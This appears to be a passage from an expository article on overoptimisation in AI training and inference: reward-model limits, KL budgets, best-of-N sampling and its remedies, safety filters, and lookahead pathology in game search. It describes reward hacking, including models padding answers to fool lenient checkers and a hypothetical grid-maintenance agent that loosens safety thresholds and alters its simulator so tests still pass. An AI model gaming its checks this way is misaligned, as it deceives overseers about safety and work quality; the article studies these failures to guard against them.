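They attribute the decline to preference data not constraining the model enough. In their smallest example there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The training loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A model that gives each half the time achieves that, but so does a model that always answers C, which nobody has rated. In the real runs, too, neither the loss nor the accuracy at predicting preferences was a useful guide to the quality of the summaries, so someone has to judge the outputs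 to find where quality peaks.

Developers now also train models against automated checks, such as unit tests or a rubric applied by a second model. When the check is exact, as with a formal proof, training has little to exploit. But many checks accept some wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that training then reinforces these errors along with correct answers, so the average reward can rise while correctness falls. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained against a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293. A model trained against the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316, though a panel of judges rejected some of the points this grader had newly awarded.

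*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar V, Gandhudi and Gangadharan G., 2026) uses a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly, so there is no doubt about the gold standard. With a lenient checker, the model learned to pad its answers. The proxy reward ended at 0.940, while the true score, which measured faithfulness, fell from 0.731 to 0.667. These results come from only 96 held-out episodes, so the size of the drop is less certain than its cause.

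### How much optimisation the data can support

A developer who has paid for a certain number of human comparisons needs to know how far to train on them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a ceiling on the possible gain. In their model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses. A new prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant, so p is a rough measure of how well old comparisons carry over to new prompts. If the trained model may move at most K nats from the starting model, its average gain in gold reward is at most

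σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The formula combines two limits, one from how far the model may move and one from the data. A model that may move only K nats can't gain more than σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the gold reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. A developer who has data on only those responses can't expect to do better than the best of them, which is at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above average if rewards follow a bell curve.

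With M = 300,000 and p = 0.01, the data limit is ln(6,001), or about 8.7 nats, and the ceiling is 4.2σ. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the limit to 11 nats, but the ceiling rises only about 12%, to 4.7σ.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves possible gains unused, while a larger one exposes the developer to the proxy's errors without raising the ceiling. Because p is a stylised quantity that a developer can't look up, the rule is more useful for adjusting a cap than for choosing one. Once pM is large, ten times the data justifies raising the cap by about 2.3 nats, whatever p is.

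Aouad and colleagues also proved that gains of this order are achievable with well-chosen comparisons, but their proof has ln(p√(2M)) in place of the data limit, which is only about 2 nats in the example. So the rule is also loose between 2 and 8.7 nats, where the theory doesn't show whether a larger budget helps.

The researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for one based on √M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the data supports slow growth more firmly than it supports the exact formula √(ln M).

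They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, but they did not run reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so a developer shouldn't use a figure from this theory, such as 8.7 nats, to cap a training run.

The ceiling levels off as K grows but never comes down, so the formula doesn't predict a fall in true reward. One step of the proof describes an ideal proxy that would prevent such a fall. This proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward, given all the comparisons. Any policy the developer chooses using the data then has an expected gold reward equal to its expected proxy reward. As in Good's theorem, a larger KL budget only adds options, so the expected gold reward of the policy that scores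 highest on this proxy can't fall. Nobody has shown that a reward model trained in the usual way comes close to this ideal, least of all on unfamiliar answers.

### Stopping before the fall

A developer without an ideal proxy can still get a guarantee by bounding the proxy's error. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* for problems in which an agent moves between finitely many states by choosing actions. The title refers to the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

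A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. Its total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. Geometrically, each policy is a point, each reward function is a direction, and the disagreement between the proxy and the true reward is the angle between their directions. The possible policies fill a region with flat walls, because frequencies can't be negative and must fit the way the environment works.

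Training moves the policy in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. In the middle of the region, this is the proxy's own direction, so the true reward also rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. Eventually the policy reaches a wall of the region and has to move along it. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each further wall, where the policy has to change direction again.

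Suppose the developer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the true reward's direction. The true reward can't fall while φ + θ is at most 90°, which is the same as requiring that

cos φ ≥ sin θ

The developer can measure cos φ without knowing the true reward, because it is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, as a share of what an unobstructed step would gain. If θ is 30°, the developer should stop when that share drops below one half. No step before then can lower the true reward, and any steps left in the budget go unused, so the method is monotone in the number of optimisation steps.

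Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule, and in none with it. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because the rule stops training as soon as any reward function within the angle θ might fall, even though the true reward would often have kept rising.

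The guarantee depends entirely on the estimate of θ. An estimate that is too large is safe but makes the developer stop sooner than necessary. If it is too small, the true reward can fall as far as it would with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the way the developer built the proxy, or from a sample of expert judgements of the true reward. For a language model, the developer must also estimate how often the model takes each action in each state, which Karwowski and colleagues expect to be resource-intensive and noisy in large environments. A rule-maker who accepts this kind of proof should therefore also ask for the evidence behind θ.

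### Very capable optimisers

In these experiments, too much optimisation led to worse summaries or lower scores. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent would do far more damage. They compare two robots. One follows a random, untrained policy, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and pursues a randomly chosen goal, which it might achieve by rearranging the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between the values of these two outcomes and call anything below it a catastrophe.

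Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if a perfect optimiser is to stay above the threshold:

(1/p) × KL(V‖v)

V is the safety threshold, and v is slightly more than the average value of optimising an unrelated goal. The KL term compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. Here p is the average chance, across environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, calculated for the outcome that is easiest to reach. It is different from the p in the data formula.

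For example, suppose V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The KL term is then about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits of information about what people want. Labeling which of two answers is better supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 labels would supply less than a seventh of that.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on few outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The developer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

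The theorem needs strong assumptions. The objective must depend only on outcomes, and the developer must fix it before the agent learns about its environment. The agent must then find the policy that exactly maximises this objective. The true reward must also be independent from one outcome to the next, so that learning how bad one blackout is gives no information about any other blackout.

Human preferences are more regular than that, so Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes form groups of equal value and p is the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p would remain tiny, but this relies on similar outcomes being reachable in the same environments. If a capable agent could nearly always reach some member of a large group, such as the futures in which the grid keeps running normally, p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. How worrying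 the theorem is for real systems depends largely on whether p is closer to tiny or to 1.

A further theorem shows that, under a mild condition, there is some proxy and some limited level of optimisation that does better than uninformed behaviour, however little information about the true reward the developer can supply. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". It supports capping the optimisation but doesn't determine where the cap should be.

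Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge a gap between their theory and current practice. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything while people use it, and it is an open question whether it might behave as if it were. They suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want as it works. That would remove the assumption of a fixed objective, but they have not yet established when it would avert a catastrophe.

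## Sampling more answers and picking the best

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged and uses extra compute to draw more answers. In the earlier example, one answer in a thousand was worthless but got the scorer's top mark. Call such an answer a trap, and suppose that another 5% of the model's answers are good. The reward model ranks everything except the traps correctly. Best-of-N then succeeds when the sample contains at least one good answer and no trap, which has probability

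0.999ᴺ − 0.949ᴺ

Here 0.999ᴺ is the chance of drawing no trap, and 0.949ᴺ is the chance of drawing neither a trap nor a good answer.

| Answers sampled (N) | 1 | 10 | 77 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 40% | 91% | 90% | 37% | 1% |

An operator who tried 10 samples and then 100 would see success rise from 40% to 90%, with no warning of what happens at 1,000.

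Real reward models can produce the same rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and used OASST, an open reward model, to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

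### Where the curve turns

When a question has a checkable answer, best-of-N succeeds if the highest score among the right answers beats the highest score among the wrong ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out what this implies when both groups of scores follow bell curves. Going from one sample to two helps if the reward model prefers a right answer to a wrong one more than half the time, which depends on the two averages. With very many samples only the extreme scores matter, and those depend mainly on how widely each group's scores are spread. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

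N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the right answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w are those of the wrong answers' scores.

The formula is very sensitive to the spreads. If the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, the turning point is about 23 samples when σ_w is 1.4, about 260 when it is 1.3, and about 268,000 when it is 1.2. A developer who slightly underestimates σ_w could therefore conclude that the turning point is far beyond any practical number of samples when it is well within reach.

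Yano and colleagues used recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had higher variance. When both are true, picking the highest-scoring answer eventually becomes less accurate as more answers are sampled.

The formula also gives a stopping rule. The program fits two bell curves to the scores as they come in, treats the curve with the higher mean as the right answers, and stops sampling once it passes the estimated turning point, but never before 32 samples. With a reward model that was especially prone to overoptimization, the rule was more accurate than best-of-N on problems where best-of-N got worse with more samples, and it needed far fewer samples. It didn't improve accuracy on problems where best-of-N kept improving. The rule also depends on the curve with the higher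 mean being the right answers, which isn't the case if the reward model scores a model's most common mistake above the right answer.

### A bound on the loss

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves a bound that doesn't assume bell curves. It uses three quantities, all defined for a single prompt.

- **Regret** is again the expected shortfall in true reward, here compared with some better policy π*.
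- **Coverage**, C, measures how hard it is to find π*'s answers by sampling from the starting model π₀. It is the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over the answers y that π* gives. If π* always gives one particular answer, and the starting model gives that answer one time in ten, then C is 10.
- **Reward-model error**, ε, is the typical gap between the proxy reward and the true reward. More exactly, ε² is the average squared gap over the starting model's ordinary answers.

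With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most

C/N + √(Nε²)

The term C/N is the loss from not having found a good enough answer yet, so it shrinks as the number of samples, N, grows. The term √(Nε²) is the loss from the reward model's errors. It grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was under the starting model, including any rare answers on which the reward model makes its worst errors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average error on the returned answers to √N times ε. In the toy case, C is 20 and ε² is 0.001, so the error term reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at 1,000 samples.

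A better proof couldn't remove the growing term, because for any ε up to 1/4 and any reasonably large N, there is a case with good coverage in which best-of-N's regret is at least about √(Nε²), ignoring logarithms. These are worst cases, and best-of-N does much better on many prompts, but the operator usually can't tell which kind of prompt they have.

The two terms balance when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), and even this best N leaves a regret of about (Cε²)^(1/3). For example, if C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best N is about 100, where each term is 0.1. At 10,000 samples, the error term alone is 1, and the bound guarantees nothing.

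### Separating caution from the number of samples

In best-of-N, the number of samples, N, controls both how widely the method searches and how far it can depart from the model's usual answers. The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses N to control the search and a separate parameter, β, to control the departure.

1. Draw N answers and score each one with the reward model.
2. Find the normalising constant λ for which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the N answers is exactly 1.
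3. Give each answer the weight w = max(0, (score − λ)/β). The weight is clipped at zero, so answers that score below λ drop out.
4. Draw another N answers and go through them one by one, accepting each with probability w/M, where M = (1 − λ)/β is the largest weight any answer could have. Return the first accepted answer. If the method accepts none, return one further ordinary answer.

Step 4, called rejection sampling, makes the method return answers in proportion to their weights without listing every possible answer.

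Suppose four sampled answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.5 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so an answer that scores 0.8 is three times as likely to be accepted as one that scores 0.6. Raising β to 0.3 gives weights of 0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2, which are closer together. Lowering β to 0.05 leaves only the top answer with any weight, so the method picks the same answer as best-of-4.

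The guarantee comes from the limit on the weights. No answer can become more than M times as likely as it was under the starting model, and M is at most about 1/β however many answers the method draws. To see the effect on the toy case, let the trap score 1, good answers 0.9 and all others 0. As N grows without limit, the chance of success settles at a level that depends only on β:

| β | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
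|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with very many samples | 48% | 97% | 88% | 0% |

At β = 0.01, the method outperforms best-of-N's peak and stays above it as the number of samples grows. At 0.1, it is so conservative that it often returns ordinary bad answers. At 0.0001, it always returns the trap.

The general bound has the same shape. Once N is larger than roughly 1/β, the regret is at most about

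√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

N doesn't appear in the bound, so drawing more samples can't weaken the guarantee. The term βC is the loss from too much caution, and ε²/β is the loss from too little. The best β is ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal to √(Cε²). For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, √(Cε²) is about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for best-of-N at its best N. The method needs about 300 samples to reach this level, compared with 100 for best-of-N, up to constants and logarithms. No method that only samples answers and scores them can guarantee a regret below a quarter of √(Cε²), so the bound can be improved only by a constant factor.

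However, the operator has to know ε and C to choose the best β, and usually knows neither. If β is ten times too large or too small in this example, one of the terms rises to about 0.3, which is worse than well-tuned best-of-N. The operator still has to tune β, but only once, because a good β stays good at every larger sample size, while a safe N for best-of-N stops being safe as soon as someone raises it.

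### A floor, with room to fall towards it

This guarantees a floor on performance, not monotonicity, although the paper says the method doesn't lose performance as N increases. According to a footnote, performance may decay with N if the method starts out better than its bound, but it will never drop below the bound.

The toy case shows such a decay when β is 0.001. If the method falls back on best-of-N whenever it accepts nothing, it behaves exactly like best-of-N up to 100 samples, peaking at 91%, and settles at about 88% with more samples. It would fail a strict monotonicity rule because of this three-point drop, although plain best-of-N loses more than fifty points by 1,000 samples. The theoretical floor also contains constants that the theorem doesn't specify, so a regulator couldn't calculate a minimum score from it.

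The decay was barely visible in the paper's experiments. The researchers generated about 20,000 answers per question with several small open models, then simulated different budgets by drawing subsets of those answers. On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism kept improving. The table shows each method's change in accuracy relative to one ordinary answer, with a budget of 8,192 samples. ArmoRM is a larger and better reward model.

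| Model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the weak reward model, best-of-N made every model do worse than answering once, and pessimism prevented that. Pessimism's own gains were small, and within the margin of error for the two Phi models. With the strong reward model, best-of-N did slightly better on three models and much better on Mistral-7B. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it used the best β found but an untuned N for best-of-N. With N tuned as well, the two methods performed about equally well.

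The theory explains that tie. GSM8K answers are either right or wrong, and for such tasks best-of-N has a tighter bound, whose search term falls exponentially with N instead of as 1/N. The operator can then stop sampling before the error term has grown much. Pessimism should have a clearer advantage on tasks with many grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs, but the paper leaves those to future work.

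### Voting, and voting combined with scores

Majority voting returns the answer that appears most often in the sample, so there is no reward model to exploit. It still fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a vote among 11 samples is right 25% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right only 2% of the time.

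Weighting the votes by a reward model's scores doesn't fix this, even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose the right answer has a true reward of 1 and appears 20% of the time, while a half-right answer has a reward of 0.5 and appears 50% of the time. The weighted votes are 0.20 and 0.25, so the half-right answer wins, and drawing more samples only makes this outcome more certain. Di and colleagues proved that every weighting scheme of this kind has cases in which regret stays large however many samples it draws.

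Their own method, Best-of-Majority, uses the votes only to remove rare answers. It draws N answers, discards any that make up less than a share α of the sample, and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. The general version may submit several answers. If the model gives an answer with probability at least α, and the reward model misjudges it by Δ, that answer adds at least αΔ² to ε². The error on any answer this common therefore can't exceed ε/√α. Larger errors are possible only on rarer answers, which the filter removes.

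With α set to 3/(4C), the regret is at most about

ε_opt + √(Cε²) + C·exp(−N/(32C))

where ε_opt is the reward model's error on the best answer. The only term that contains N shrinks as N grows. Di and colleagues also proved that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms.

The tests used the model Qwen3-4B and a reward model specialised in mathematics. On competition problems, with between 100 and 2,000 samples, majority voting stayed low and best-of-N tended to get worse as the number of samples grew. From 200 samples upwards, Best-of-Majority beat both and "does not decrease significantly", which allows for small falls. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, with 500 samples per problem, best-of-N scored 83.6%, majority voting 86.4% and Best-of-Majority between 86% and 87.4%, depending on α. At its best, Best-of-Majority solved only five more problems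 than majority voting.

The filter works only when answers repeat. Two attempts to solve an equation can end in the same number, but a model asked for an essay will almost never write the same one twice. The theory also assumes that there is a single best answer.

### What "scaling-monotonic" promises

Di and colleagues define a method as scaling-monotonic if it keeps regret below any chosen target once the sample is large enough and the reward model accurate enough. A method can meet this definition and still get worse when N increases by one, as Best-of-Majority does in a version of the toy case where all the good answers end in the same number and the bad ones stay scattered. C is 20, so the filter's threshold, α, is 3.75%. In a sample of 26, an answer that appears once makes up 3.8% and passes the filter, and the method succeeds 72% of the time. In a sample of 27, a single appearance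 is only 3.7%, so the good answer has to appear at least twice, and the success rate drops to 39%. With thousands of samples, it rises to nearly 100%.

An operator can avoid this drop by changing the threshold α along with N. Di and colleagues used a threshold of 1.5% for 100 samples and 0.5% for more than 100 in their tests on competition problems. The threshold then becomes part of the method, and a monotonicity rule would have to specify in advance how it changes.

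*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses "scaling-monotonic" for a different guarantee, that for any fixed β the bound holds at every sufficiently large N. A method can meet this guarantee without meeting the formal definition. If the reward model in the toy case were perfect, InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.1 would still succeed only 52.5% of the time however many samples it drew, because a fixed β limits how strongly it favors high-scoring answers even when the scores are reliable. To satisfy the definition, the operator would have to choose a smaller β. A developer who claims that a method is scaling-monotonic should say which guarantee they mean and which parameters stay fixed.

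### Is best-of-N good enough?

The case against best-of-N depends partly on how one measures quality. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that expected true reward is often an artificial measure, because people who compare two answers say which is better but not by how much. The paper instead uses the win rate, the chance that the method's answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model, with ties counting half. It likewise measures the reward model's error by how often the model picks the wrong winner between two ordinary answers.

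Measured by win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It does badly on expected reward when a few rare answers have true rewards very far from their scores, but such answers barely affect win rate, which only counts wins. Sriraman and Block also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can have a win-rate regret many times larger than that of a simpler rule, even with the best β.

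That simpler rule is their own remedy for the fall in performance at large N, which the win rate doesn't prevent. It ranks the N answers by score and returns a random one from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 20 and 1,000 samples, it picks at random from the top 50. No answer can become more than about M times as likely as before, and N appears in the regret bound only in a term that shrinks as 1/N. In the toy case, the rule succeeds about 98% of the time with very many samples, because only 2% of the answers in the top 5% are traps.

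Sriraman and Block describe the rule's performance as monotone in N, but what they prove is again a bound. When the reward model is perfect and there are no ties, the win rate of a random pick from the top K of N answers is

1 − (K + 1)/(2(N + 1))

With M = 20, sampling N = 20 answers gives K = 1 and a win rate of 95.2%, while N = 21 gives K = 2 and a win rate of 93.2%. The rate then climbs, dips again at N = 41, and approaches 97.5% as N grows. If the operator uses only multiples of 20 for N, these dips disappear.

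The paper still expects best-of-N to "remain the dominant alignment algorithm when monotonicity is not required", since the new rule performs about as well but has a parameter to tune. That seems reasonable for a chatbot whose worst answers are only unhelpful. Win rate is a poor measure for a safety requirement, because it counts a disastrous answer the same as a slightly worse one, so a method could score 99% even if it caused a catastrophe in the other 1% of comparisons.

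### Rare answers that deserve their scores

Caution makes results worse when the reward model correctly gives a rare answer a high score. If the trap in the toy case were instead an outstanding answer with the same probability and score, Best-of-1,000 would return it 63% of the time. InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.01 would return it about 3% of the time, exactly as often as it returned the trap, because the score is the same in both cases.

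Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, make this objection and propose adjusting the caution to each prompt. Their method uses roughly the top √N scores to estimate how heavy the upper tail is. When extreme scores are common, it uses cautious weights that grow linearly with the score. When they are rare, it moves towards weights that grow exponentially, which favour the top answers much more strongly. In tests with up to 1,024 samples, true reward levelled off early with InferenceTimePessimism and eventually declined with best-of-N. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than InferenceTimePessimism and did not decline.

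Their analysis probably makes pessimism look more conservative than it has to be. It treats the pessimistic weight as proportional to the score, whereas the original method first subtracts the threshold λ, which lets a small β single out a few top answers. The shape of the score distribution also doesn't show whether a particular high-scoring answer is actually good. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and that the formula linking it to the level of caution is a heuristic.

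Yu and colleagues, including Block, who helped develop InferenceTimePessimism, argue that it is too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers alike. Their method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts badly on a new answer, the reward model probably can't score that answer reliably, so the method subtracts a penalty from the score. On GSM8K, this raised peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6%, and accuracy at 512 samples from 71.5% to 81.1%. The remaining drop of 1.5 points from the peak is small, but it would still violate a strict monotonicity rule.

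On the harder reasoning tasks, the penalty alone gave 22.1% at 512 samples, while combining it with the reward score gave 11%. A developer would have been better off ignoring the reward model on these tasks.

### Sampling behind a safety filter

Many systems discard answers that a safety model flags and then return the highest-scoring answer left. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that this method can fail in the same way as best-of-N, so the filter does not guarantee that safety stays constant while quality rises with N. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher than any safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and at least 99% of the time with 500.

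A filter with excellent average accuracy doesn't prevent this. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which the average errors of the filter and the reward model are both arbitrarily small, yet sampling enough answers makes an unsafe choice almost certain. If a fraction s of answers is unsafe but passes the filter, a few times 1/s samples are enough. In their experiments with language models, the chance that an unsafe answer outscored every safe one rose with the number of samples, and this drove the increase in unsafe choices.

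Pessimistic selection puts a ceiling on the problem that doesn't depend on N. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter, and let C now measure how strongly the selection concentrates on a few of them, with C = 1 meaning a random pick. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is then at most

κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ))

With κ = 1% and C = 5, the ceiling is 21%, which is far below near-certainty but still high given that only 1% of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe. Even a random pick returns an unsafe answer with probability κ, so cautious selection can't make up for errors in the filter. Wachi and colleagues also found that pessimistic selection is not always safer than filtered best-of-N, depending on the reward model. If the reward model scores unsafe answers low, choosing the top answer avoids them more reliably than choosing cautiously.

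## Searching further ahead

Best-of-N scores only finished answers. A program that plans ahead also has to evaluate unfinished situations, such as a mid-game chess position, and it uses those evaluations to choose its next move. The resource here is how far or how widely the program searches before choosing.

The standard method for two-player games is minimax search. Call the players Max and Min. The program builds a tree of positions from Max's possible moves, Min's replies to each, Max's answers to those, and so on. It can rarely follow a game to the end, so it stops after a fixed number of moves, called the search depth, and uses a formula called an evaluation function to estimate how good each position there is for Max. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest value among the positions that can follow it if Max is to move, and the lowest if Min is. Max plays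 the move with the highest value.

A search that reaches the end of the game makes perfect choices, but when a search stops short of the end, looking further ahead can make its choices worse. The computer scientists Don Beal and Dana Nau found this in mathematical models of games in about 1980, and researchers call it lookahead pathology. Until then, nearly everyone had assumed that deeper search helped, because chess programs that looked further ahead played better.

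### How errors climb the tree

Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) described a family of trees called G(m, n). Every position is a win for one side if both play perfectly. Wherever the choice of move matters, m of the moves are correct and n are mistakes. The evaluation function makes random errors, independent of each other and equally common at every depth. Nau proved that as the search gets deeper, the chance of a correct move tends to m/(m + n), the same as when choosing at random. This holds for almost every such evaluation function and for all but finitely many values of m and n.

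The simplest of these trees, G(1, 1), shows why. Suppose the evaluation function mistakes wins for losses, and losses for wins, 10% of the time. Max has one winning move and one losing move. At depth 1, the program judges the two resulting positions directly. It gets both right 81% of the time. It gives them the same value 18% of the time and then chooses at random. Overall, it finds the winning move 90% of the time.

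At depth 2, the program judges the positions after Min's replies instead. Both replies to the winning move leave Max winning, but the program takes the minimum, so the move looks good only if it judges both positions correctly, which happens 81% of the time. After the losing move, Min has one good reply and one bad one. The losing move looks good if the program misjudges the position after the good reply and not the other, which happens 9% of the time. With coin tosses for ties, the chance of a correct choice is ½(1 + 0.81 − 0.09), or 86%. Repeating the calculation for deeper searches gives:

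| Search depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the correct move | 90% | 86% | 83% | 77% | 67% | 59% | 53% |
| Chance that both moves get the same value | 18% | 25% | 29% | 37% | 48% | 56% | 64% |

By depth 10, the two moves usually look identical and the program is mostly tossing coins.

Nau then found the same effect in a game that people could play. Judea Pearl had invented the game to study how efficient search procedures are. The board is a grid of randomly placed 1s and 0s. One player cuts it in half vertically and throws one half away, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If it holds a 1, whoever moved last wins. A natural evaluation function counts the 1s that remain.

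Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, calculated how often minimax picks the right move when only one of two moves wins. With 15 moves left, it was right 58.8% of the time at depth 1 and 50.1% at depth 13. An operator who kept adding depth would have seen accuracy fall at almost every step until depth 14, where the search reached enough of the ending to be right every time. Positions were estimated by counting 1s, which becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game, so deeper searches short of depth 14 chose worse despite using better estimates.

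### Why chess programs improve with depth

Nau's explanation was that nearby chess positions resemble each other. A strong position usually leads to other strong positions, whereas the two halves of the board in Pearl's game are unrelated. To test this, he kept the rules and the evaluation function but changed how the board was filled. Each branch of the game tree received +1 or −1 at random, and a square held a 1 if the branches leading to it had a positive sum. Squares reached through mostly the same branches therefore tended to hold the same value. With 14 moves left, accuracy in the new game rose from 87.7% at depth 1 to 98.1% at depth 12, whereas in the original game it had fallen from 60.1% to 50.1%.

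Pearl doubted that real games have enough of this similarity. He pointed instead to traps, moves that end the game abruptly. A search that reaches a checkmate near the top of the tree gets an exact value there, and such values stop errors from building up.

A third explanation is that the models allow only two values, win and loss. In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek rebuilt Beal's model with real-number values and normally distributed errors, and the pathology disappeared. Each move changes a position's value by a limited amount, so positions near an undecided root are also close to undecided. Positions further down can be clearly won or lost, and an error of the same size seldom makes a clear win look like a loss. The pathology returned when Luštrek allowed only a few distinct values, because repeatedly taking maxima and minima eliminates the extreme values until only two are left.

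All three answers could be true of chess at once, since each describes a condition that is enough to prevent the pathology in some model. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) describes a 2010 study in which Nau and others combined several explanations. The pathology was worst when positions had many possible moves, nearby positions had little similarity, and the evaluation function had few distinct values. Nau and others also found it in some sub-games of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. So searching deeper can improve a program's play over whole games and still worsen it in certain positions.

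The effect also occurs without an opponent. Luštrek found it to be frequent but weak in a path-finding program run on maps from commercial computer games. The program searched again only after taking as many steps as its search depth, so a shallower search was less thorough but gave the program more chances to correct its mistakes.

### Falling back on a shallower judgement

In *Error Minimizing Minimax*, Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009) identified the positions in a game tree where looking ahead increases the error. Suppose Max has two moves and the evaluation function is wrong with probability e. If both moves win, the program misjudges the position only when it misjudges both moves, which has probability e². If only one wins, the probability is e(1 − e). If both lose, a single mistake is enough, and the probability is 1 − (1 − e)². At e = 10%, these are 1%, 9% and 19%. Looking ahead therefore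 increases the error only at positions where every move loses, and every game that both sides can win contains such positions.

Their method, error-minimising minimax, calculates two error rates at each position: one for the value that comes up from below, and one for evaluating the position directly. It keeps whichever judgement has the lower rate. In one of their examples, Max has two moves and the evaluation function errs 10% of the time:

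1. After the first move, both of Min's replies look like wins for Max. That conclusion is wrong if either judgement is wrong, so its error rate is 19%. Direct evaluation also calls the position a win, with an error rate of 10%, so the method uses 10%.
2. After the second move, one reply looks like a win for Max and the other like a loss, so the position counts as a loss. The error rate is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, and the method keeps it.
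3. Max's position therefore looks like a win. This is wrong if the first judgement is wrong and the second is right. Ordinary minimax has an error rate of 0.19 × 0.91, or 17.3%. The new method has 0.10 × 0.91, or 9.1%.

The estimated error can never exceed 10%, the error rate without any search. This guarantees a floor on performance, but not monotonicity. In the same example, a search of depth 1 has an error rate of 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, so going to depth 2 raises the estimated error very slightly.

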